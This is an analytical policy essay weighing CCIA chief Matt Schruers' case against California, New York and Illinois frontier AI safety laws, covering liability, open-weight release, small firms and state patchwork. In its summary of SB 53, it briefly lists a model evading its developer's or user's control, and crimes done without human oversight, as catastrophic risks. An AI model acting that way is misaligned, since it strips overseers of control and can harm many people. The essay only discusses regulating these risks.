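# Matt Schruers' argument that state AI safety rules harm innovation and open-source models

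## Who Schruers and CCIA are, and which state laws they oppose

Matt Schruers is president and chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade association for technology and communications companies. Since 2024, CCIA has asked lawmakers or governors in California, New York and Illinois to reject or rewrite bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It argues that such rules slow innovation, discourage companies from publishing their models and leave businesses with a different law in each state. Schruers makes this argument in Washington, but his staff and CCIA's coalition partners wrote most of it.

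Schruers, a lawyer, joined CCIA from the firm Morrison & Foerster in 2005 and became the association's vice president of law and policy in 2010. CCIA (2019) announced his promotion to chief operating officer in June 2019, and he later became its head. CCIA's biography, *Matthew Schruers*, lists his subjects as internet law, intellectual property, competition and trade. He has taught the first two at Georgetown and American University.

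CCIA is a nonprofit founded in 1972, with offices in Washington, Brussels and the United Kingdom. It lobbies legislators, files and joins lawsuits, publishes economic research and runs a State Policy Center. In January 2021, CCIA's home page listed Amazon, Facebook, Google, eBay and Cloudflare among its members, and Cloudflare's site lists CCIA among its trade associations. Google develops the Gemini models, and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, released the Llama models. CCIA's members have therefore included companies that the state bills target directly, as well as many that only use or resell AI.

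### The terms of the dispute

The bills concern foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these. Most of the bills count a model as frontier if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^26. Training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of California's current law, acknowledges that more efficient training may let developers reach catastrophic capabilities with less compute. The law therefore directs a state department to recommend updated definitions every year.

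The developer is the company that trains the model. Other companies build products on it, and some fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. Much of the dispute concerns third-party misuse, where someone other than the developer uses the model to cause harm.

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, which is called open-weight. CCIA and most legislators use "open source" to mean roughly the same thing. According to the committee's analysis, openness is a trade-off because it lets outside experts examine a model but also lets bad actors alter it more easily.

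Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Federal law prevails over any state rule that directly contradicts it, but Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. Or it can set a national minimum and let more protective state laws stand, which is called floor preemption. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law of either kind. The closest House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline on November 19 that changes that clause to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

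### Three claims, and who makes them

CCIA mainly argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. On its general policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, CCIA asks for legislation under which "developers and deployers are not held liable for the harmful actions of users", and for liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. These two requests conflict if a user does harm with a dangerous capability that only the developer could have removed before release, because the developer was then best placed to prevent it.

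CCIA also argues that duties on developers burden open-weight models and small firms most. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor how others use them, so it cannot measure or control the risk of being held liable for their conduct. Small firms suffer, CCIA says, because they build on models that larger companies release. CCIA (2025) predicted that New York's bill would force many open projects to close or leave the state.

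CCIA also wants one national standard, and warns that any state regulating broadly alone will put itself at a competitive disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, so it could meet the demand for a national rule and still violate the principle that law should address uses. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July.

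Schruers' own written statements are far more general than this. When three House members proposed a national AI commission in June 2023, he said he wanted regulation "carefully calibrated to encourage beneficial uses of AI without slowing innovation" (CCIA, 2023). In April 2025, before a House hearing on competitiveness, he spoke of a global race and cited recent advances by the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a reason to build energy and computing infrastructure (CCIA, 2025). DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but he drew no conclusion from that. In March 2026 he welcomed the White House's proposals for federal AI legislation. He said that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge" and would forfeit a chance to advance American competitiveness (CCIA, 2026).

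None of the three statements mentions open-weight models, developer liability or a state bill. Schruers asks for calibration in 2023 and again in 2026 but doesn't describe a rule that he would consider calibrated. Supporters of regulation use similar language. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Gavin Newsom praised the state's new law for protecting communities while letting the AI industry thrive. CCIA had opposed that law unless legislators amended it.

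He was more specific on December 1, 2026, at a Washington panel on preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. He said inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of difficult states. His example of an actual conflict came from online safety laws, some of which require age verification while restricting the personal data a company would need to perform it. Those requirements do conflict, but they come from a different body of law than the frontier-model statutes. He also played down preemption as a goal, saying "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," and said what mattered was whether the country had a harmonized approach.

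Schruers' staff make the detailed case. Khara Boender, then state policy director, warned in 2024 that California's first bill would probably affect startups (CCIA, 2024). Kyle Sepe, who handles the Northeast, wrote *AB 6453* (2025), CCIA's letter opposing New York's bill. Megan Stokes, state policy director in 2026, wrote to the governor of Illinois. Trevor Wagener, the chief economist, estimated for CCIA what federal preemption would be worth.

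CCIA made other arguments to lawmakers through coalitions. The objection to "regulating the technology itself" comes from the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a letter that a Chamber lobbyist signed on behalf of 14 organizations, including CCIA. CCIA also joined the letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Signing such letters commits CCIA to their positions, but is weaker evidence of what Schruers himself thinks.

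### The bills

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the measures. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have tied fines to deaths, injuries and damage. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024).

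Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Its core is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
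- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template but also requires audits, which the same law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* identifies as the main difference. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares all three states' laws and estimates that only a few companies and models may currently meet the revenue and compute thresholds, though the number could rise quickly by 2030.

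| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train; computing-cluster operators | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs for training frontier models | Same thresholds as SB 53; exempts universities doing academic research | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
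| **Main duties** | Safety protocol before training; ability to shut the model down; risk assessment before release; outside audit; no release at unreasonable risk | Safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; whistleblower protection | Published safety protocol; yearly review; incident reports within 72 hours | Close to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower section | Close to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, a yearly independent audit, and a disclosure filing and fees |
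| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
| **Status** | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 19, 2025, subject to agreed amendments | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
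| **CCIA's position** | Opposed; joined a request for a veto | Opposed unless amended | Opposed; urged a veto | CCIA's 2025 letters predate this text | Requested a veto over the audits |
| **Terms described by** | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Davis Wright Tremaine | KPMG | Davis Wright Tremaine |

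The bills differ most in what triggers a penalty. SB 1047 could have penalized a developer for harm its model caused, while SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making misleading statements about these matters. CCIA's complaint that states punish developers for other people's acts therefore applies much more to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

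CCIA's objections to SB 53 were correspondingly milder. In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in part, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet welcomed recent amendments and asked for more. They wanted the bill to say that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and stronger protection for trade secrets. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, so the letter shows CCIA's position in early September 2025 but may not reflect its view of the final law.

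One of the letter's requests is hard to reconcile with the claim about small firms. The three groups objected to the $500 million revenue threshold because it excused smaller developers, who, they wrote, can also build risky models. They gave DeepSeek as an example. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But removing the threshold would impose on small developers the heavier duties it spares them. The groups' answer was that a law built around company size misses small but dangerous models while burdening responsible ones.

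In Illinois, CCIA narrowed its objections to one provision, the audit requirement. In CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), dated June 5, Stokes did not object to safety frameworks or incident reports. She argued that nobody could yet perform the audits credibly because the field had no recognized certification standards, licensing or established oversight of auditors. She asked Illinois to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible before imposing any duty. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill a month later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

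SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Stokes disputed that accepted standards for this work existed, and the gap she identified was real. But the law also requires auditors to have access to expertise in frontier-model safety, and it delays the first audits until 2028, which gives standards bodies about 18 months from the signing. Schruers returned to the subject on the December panel, where he said lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and against what standard. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

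## Whether developer liability would discourage open-weight release

CCIA's argument about open-weight models appears most fully in two letters. CCIA joined the first, from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), on SB 1047. Kyle Sepe wrote the second, on New York's RAISE Act, for CCIA (2025). Taken together, they argue that:

1. Developers cannot foresee or control what other people do with their models.
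2. Developers who publish weights have even less control, because they have no contact with the people who download them.
3. The bills would make developers answer for the resulting harm anyway.
4. RAISE would also void the license terms that open-source developers use to disclaim liability.
5. Developers would therefore stop publishing weights.

### What developers can foresee and control

No developer can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but the bills covered a much narrower set of outcomes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with "critical harms": mass-casualty attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity. The cyberattacks and crimes counted only if they caused mass casualties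 or at least $500 million in damage. The Chamber complained that the definition could include automated phishing, but phishing counted only if it caused harm on that scale.

A developer can test whether a model helps with such things before knowing who will use it. The Chamber's example of misuse was a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the developer never used. That would be hard to control, but the Chamber evidently foresaw it. It is much harder to predict how capable a modified copy will be years later, when others have better data and tools.

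New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* (2024) cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that safety is "not a model property" because it depends on how people deploy the model. If he is right, testing the model alone may reveal little, and the law should address uses. This supports CCIA's position on SB 1047. In a statement by Khara Boender, CCIA (2024) called on regulators to "hold bad actors accountable for abusing technology". In a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), CCIA and the other signatories asked New York to target specific misuses.

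Holding the person who misuses a model liable works well for ordinary crimes. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and a court can order repayment. Liability works less well for an attack that kills hundreds of people, because the attacker may be dead, unidentified or unable to pay. The developer may be the only party the law can usefully influence in advance.

CCIA is right that developers lose control when they publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI reforms scare all developers, not just big tech* reports more than eight million downloads of Meta's open Llama 3 model in one month, and points out that no developer could take those files back. A company that hosts its own model can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but a company that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies already downloaded. CCIA argues that this loss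 of control reduces the developer's responsibility. Supporters of SB 1047 accept that control is lost but argue that the responsibility moves earlier, so the developer has to do its testing before release.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The Chamber told Governor Newsom that SB 1047 demanded "unrealistic guarantees", and compared developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for other people's products. The final bill did neither. It required developers to take reasonable care, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties for harm only if a violation had caused it. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

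- the quality of its safety protocol and how faithfully it followed it;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

A developer that met this standard would not have violated the bill merely because someone later misused its model. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

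Some of the confusion may come from earlier drafts. New America, writing two days before the Assembly's final vote, still criticized a "reasonable assurance" requirement that is not in the final text. But the Chamber wrote after the vote and quoted "reasonable care." It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not eliminate every possibility of critical harm. Under the bill, it could be, because the ban applied only to unreasonable risks. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* lists claims about the safety threshold among the opponents' most significant misrepresentations.

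A stronger version of the Chamber's worry concerns legal uncertainty. Courts had never applied the reasonable care standard to the release of a frontier model. Comparing a developer with others would help little because there were so few, and even fewer published weights. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. A cautious company lawyer might well have advised against a release that a court would later have found reasonable.

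The Chamber's objection about modified copies was stronger. Brookings acknowledges that under the May 2024 version someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Wiener promised to fix this for models that others had fine-tuned substantially, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. In the final version, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. That is almost a third of the computing power that defined a frontier model, so most fine-tuning would have fallen far below that threshold.

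The bill was unclear about those smaller projects. It made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", but the definition, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That may have been a drafting error. Either way, the developer had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for risks from later modifications, including fine-tuning. The Chamber was therefore right that developers would have to think about what others might build, but wrong to say they would be liable for any harm that followed, whatever precautions they had taken.

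In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly opposed ending the original developer's responsibility for a model once someone else fine-tunes it, however slightly. He thought such a rule would leave open models with almost no rules, because a developer could comply by adding precautions that others can easily undo.

The Chamber also objected to a "kill switch". The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled, so the rule was no obstacle to publishing weights. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the senator cited this limit when he argued that the bill would not harm open source. A California State Assembly committee analysis also stated that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

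The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that others could trace a model's actions back to it, a duty that fit open-weight release less well. Tech Policy Press argues that this would require a level of surveillance inconsistent with open release, and compares it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The bill required tracing only "to the extent reasonably possible", which might have excused a developer with no access to its users, but it contained no explicit exemption for such developers.

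### What RAISE would have required

New York's bill changed quickly, and CCIA's objections fit some versions much better than others. When Sepe wrote on June 3, the current Assembly version was one that FastDemocracy dates to May 16, 2025. The original March bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has the same wording on third parties and waivers as the New York State Senate's June 3 version, so the May version very probably had it too.

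| | SB 1047, final version | RAISE, early June 2025 | RAISE, as passed June 12, 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bars release at unreasonable risk** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **When misuse by others counts** | The model caused or materially enabled the harm | The developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely | The developer's activities were a substantial factor, and the misuse was foreseeable and preventable | No penalty for the harm itself |
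| **Voids liability waivers** | Yes, for violations of the bill | Yes, for violations of the bill | No | No |
| **Requires ability to shut down the model** | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No | No |

Sepe wrote that RAISE required that developers "be held liable for the actions of third parties", but none of these versions contains such a requirement. The early versions barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and imposed fines for doing so. They counted harm by another person only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely".

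Sepe's letter omits this limit, though it was weak because it did not depend on whether the developer could have foreseen or prevented the misuse. A capable model makes many tasks easier, so a court might have found that an attacker's use of one met the test even if the developer had been careful. Sepe's complaint about unforeseeable uses was fair on this point.

His complaint about waivers was partly right. The early versions of RAISE did void contract terms that waived a developer's liability or shifted it to users, but only for violations of RAISE itself. Most of the protection in open-source licenses would have remained, such as disclaimers of liability for a bug that damaged a user's business. Sepe traced such clauses back to the first GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source license, and wrote that without them open-source developers "cannot function". Hyperdimensional's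 *SB 1047 is Amended* likewise credits broad waivers with much of open-source software's success.

A waiver would have done little to protect developers under RAISE anyway. A license binds only the people who accept it, so it cannot stop the attorney general from seeking a fine. At most, a developer could have required users to reimburse it for the fine, a promise that is worth something from a large corporate customer but almost nothing from an anonymous downloader. Sepe argued that the clause would particularly harm open models, but it may have hurt companies with negotiated contracts more. SB 1047 contained a nearly identical clause, which the Chamber's letter doesn't mention.

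Alex Bores, the Assembly member who introduced RAISE, met both objections by changing the bill. Open States' *S 6953* dates the new Senate version to June 9 and its passage by both houses to June 12. In the matching text from the New York State Assembly, another person's misuse counted against the developer only if:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
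- a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

This demanding test might have excluded some of the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, because a rare attack may be foreseeable without being probable. The new version also dropped the waiver clause, created no private right to sue and let developers argue that someone else was responsible. It kept the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

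CCIA's public position hardly changed. On June 17, five days after the vote, CCIA said the bill would "eliminate the legal protections that developers currently use" and expose them to lawsuits. If "legal protections" meant license waivers, as it did in Sepe's letter, CCIA was describing a clause legislators had already removed.

The AI Alliance (2025), a group backed by Meta and IBM, seems to have read the newer version. In a June 10 letter, it said RAISE would likely be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It also objected to the bill's reliance on "untested concepts" such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent misuse. Foreseeability is one of the oldest ideas in negligence law, but courts have rarely had to apply it to AI models, so a developer deciding whether to publish would have had few precedents to go on.

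### Engines, mechanics and misuse

The three coalition and CCIA letters all compared AI developers to the makers of cars or engines. The Chamber asked Newsom to imagine requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody could ever build something dangerous with their engine. Sepe wrote that if a mechanic modified an engine and made it explode, the mechanic would be liable, not the engine maker. The R Street letter compared RAISE to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road.

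Sepe's mechanic analogy fits someone who fine-tunes a model and makes it dangerous, and New York law largely supports him. The state's highest court held in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) that a manufacturer is not liable for a defective design when someone else substantially alters a safe product and makes it dangerous. But the same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of foreseeable modifications.

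But Sepe went on to ask why AI should be different when third parties modify a model "or the way in which it is used". The mechanic analogy doesn't apply to the second case, because no one has altered the model. If someone uses an unmodified published model to plan an attack, the question is whether the developer released something unreasonably dangerous.

Product liability law already requires something similar of manufacturers. They must build each item as designed, choose a reasonably safe design, warn of dangers that are not obvious, and allow for some foreseeable misuse. Car makers do not intend their cars to crash, but since *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) American courts have increasingly required them to design cars that protect people in a crash. Car makers pay only for injuries that a defect in the car caused or made worse.

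The law is more favorable to developers in other respects. A company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds around it, which was the Chamber's main point. Courts also often decline to hold a manufacturer liable for a user's deliberate crime. They have not settled whether model weights are a "product", but if they are not, ordinary negligence may still apply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) cites the state's general negligence statute, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

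By the time RAISE passed, its test for third-party harm looked much like these existing rules. The main difference was that the attorney general could act against a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. Cars face preventive controls too, since federal law requires manufacturers to certify that new vehicles meet safety standards before selling them. Separate laws govern how people drive. The comparison with cars therefore gives little support to regulating uses instead of products.

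### Disclosure laws and the evidence so far

The liability argument barely applies to the laws that followed. The New York State Assembly's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June 2025 text and replaces it with disclosure requirements.

The amended RAISE Act applies to open-weight releases because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and follow their own safety frameworks. These frameworks must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, but large developers do not have to prevent misuse of published copies. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer determines that one occurred or learns enough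 to reasonably believe that one did, so a developer with no contact with its users does not break the law by failing to notice what they do.

California moved in the same direction. When SB 53 was in committee, a State Assembly analysis described an amendment that would make developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. It noted that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to have that ability.

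Disclosure could still discourage some releases indirectly. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and a framework that relies on monitoring users would be hard to follow for a model anyone can download. The developer would have to write different safeguards for open-weight models or keep the weights private. A published risk assessment might also become evidence in a negligence suit, since RAISE leaves other laws in force. These burdens are much smaller than the liability that CCIA warned about.

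CCIA's main prediction remains untested because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York replaced the June 2025 version of RAISE before it took effect. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but its effects can only show how developers respond to disclosure rules. A count of open-weight releases would be poor evidence even of that, because SB 53 covers only models above its compute threshold and a company could keep publishing smaller models that the law doesn't cover.

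A fall in releases would be just as hard to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", two months before Newsom signed SB 53. If Meta now publishes less, its own view of the risks or a wish to protect its investment could explain the change just as well as the law. A more useful test would be whether the same companies became less willing to publish models just above the threshold than models just below it, but very few companies train models that large.

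## Whether state rules burden small firms and conflict with each other

At the December 1 panel, Schruers complained that state AI rules cost small businesses too much and vary so widely that a national company struggles to follow them all. Keith reports that Schruers wanted a consistent standard companies could follow in all 50 states. His one example of a direct conflict concerned age verification, and Keith reports none from the frontier-model laws.

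Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, disagreed with Schruers on the panel. Fiefia's frontier AI bill failed earlier in 2026 after the Trump administration opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring it back. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress could learn from. He would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

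Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, agreed with Schruers that a federal law could bring consistency. But he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Federal law would override any state rule that contradicted it, as it does now. CCIA probably wouldn't welcome a standard that strict, since it asked Illinois's governor to veto that state's audit requirement.

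### What small firms pay

The frontier laws impose almost no direct costs on small firms, because they apply only to models above the compute threshold and impose the expensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models may come from smaller companies.

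A smaller company that crossed the compute threshold would have to publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. This report can be part of the model card, a summary that many developers already publish. The company would also have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers in both the New York State Senate's amending bill and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act.

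A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is a harder case. Both texts count the original training run toward the 10^26 total, so the startup's version could qualify as a frontier model even if the startup did very little training. New York avoids the problem by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The Illinois text is less clear, because it covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run. It would be odd to read this as covering a startup with one rented server, and even then the startup would have only the light duties, but its lawyer would still have to consider the possibility.

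Engine, which lobbies for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a standard written for the largest models "still impacts the startups that build on top of them." Engine does not explain how, but a developer could raise its prices to cover the cost of compliance, or it could delay or withdraw a model that startups depend on.

Higher prices are unlikely to matter much to startups. Engine gives no figure for compliance costs, but suppose a developer spent $5 million a year to follow all three laws. That would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. If the company passed the whole amount on to its customers, a startup that spends $200,000 a year on access to its models would pay about $2,000 more. The percentage would be much lower for larger developers.

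Losing access to a model would hurt a startup far more. Schruers warned that some services might leave difficult states, and a small company might well leave. A frontier developer would have to give up its customers in California, New York and Illinois to escape all three laws, which mostly require it to publish documents and report incidents. OpenAI, one such developer, endorsed the Illinois bill.

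Engine has a better case against other kinds of state law. It counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, at least a dozen of which became law. Oregon's law lets individuals sue. By Engine's account, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things as ordinary as simulating human conversation, and lets people sue for $150,000 in damages. Georgia's law covers chatbots embedded in other products, with no exemption. None of these laws depends on training compute, so a five-person company with a tutoring app may have to comply with several of them. Schruers' warnings about differing definitions and costs for small businesses apply well to these laws.

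That is awkward for CCIA's broader position that states should regulate uses of AI instead of model development. As Engine describes, legislators are already moving toward rules for particular uses, and these differ between states and industries. If legislators dropped the frontier laws and wrote more of these rules, small firms could have more to comply with. CCIA could answer that it wants to penalize people who misuse AI, while many of these laws penalize the companies that build the products. Penalizing misusers instead would help startups, but they would still need to know what counts as misuse in each state.

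CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also repeats the joint letter's objection to SB 53's revenue threshold, although that threshold protects small developers. It criticizes the law for focusing on large developers when "small companies can create powerful models that pose safety risks." That may be true, but it is an argument for regulating more small companies.

### One large developer in three states

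The claim about conflicting laws is easier to test. Take a developer with more than $500 million in revenue that offers a frontier model nationwide. Its main duties look like this:

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What satisfies every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | One document |
| **Ordinary incident report** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | The same facts, sent to each state within 72 hours |
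| **Incident with imminent danger to life** | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | A report to the right authority within 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | One audit a year |
| **Ownership and contact statement, with a share of the regulator's costs** | None | Every two years | Every year | Separate filings in New York and Illinois |

The framework takes the most work, but one document should be enough for both New York and Illinois. The two states list the same ten subjects in almost the same words. These include how the developer sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally. New York asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these subjects, while Illinois asks how it "approaches" them, so a framework detailed enough for New York would cover Illinois too. Both states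 require a yearly review and give the developer 30 days to publish and justify any major change.

Crowell & Moring advises companies to build a single compliance program for all three states. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical.

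The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company can meet all of them by following the shortest. New York and Illinois also define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, so a company doesn't have to decide separately in each state whether something counts. It does have to send the report to several offices, which adds paperwork at a bad moment but hardly makes the rules contradictory. New York's report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's goes to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.

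A future federal rule that covers only incident reporting could reduce the duplication in New York but not in Illinois. New York's office may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision, but only for a federal standard that also requires independent audits equivalent to those Illinois requires.

The audit is the biggest difference. Schruers wanted lawmakers to first define what an audit measures and the standards for it. The engrossed Illinois text covers what an audit measures fairly well. It requires the auditor to say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Schruers has a better point about the missing standards. Without any special standard, an auditor can check whether a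 company followed its framework, but judging the quality of its tests for dangerous capabilities is much harder.

Fiefia raised a different problem, that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. The Illinois text bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. It still lets the developer choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

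One audit could also have consequences in the other states. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. If the developer uses the same framework everywhere, the attorneys general of California and New York might learn from the report that it broke promises it had also made in their states. Both states can fine large developers for that.

Crowell & Moring describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as adding to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Crowell & Moring's description fits the laws' current duties better.

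State rules may still diverge. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, New York's financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the amended law, and it could add details that California doesn't require. Connecticut's SB 5, a broader law passed in 2026, also regulates frontier developers. Other states may split over audits. A pending Michigan bill would require third-party audits, while a Massachusetts bill would only have developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS nonetheless finds broad agreement on safety frameworks and notes that the most demanding proposals failed, while laws close to existing industry practice passed.

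Fiefia's proposed division of labor is therefore a little odd, because he would give Congress the subject on which state laws already agree most and leave the states the subjects on which small companies face the most varied rules. There may be good reasons for that, since a deepfake law can suit local conditions in a way that a bioweapons rule can't. But it would do little to help the businesses Schruers said he was worried about.

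### How many AI laws there are

CCIA relies heavily on the number of bills as evidence of fragmentation. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by Trevor Wagener, counts 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, with at least one new law in 40 states. Wagener warned that each state could keep passing two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", until AI adoption slowed to a crawl.

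The count of 131 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures and covers AI bills on every subject. Its data was last updated on July 10, 2025. Governors signed all three frontier laws after that date, so the count includes none of them.

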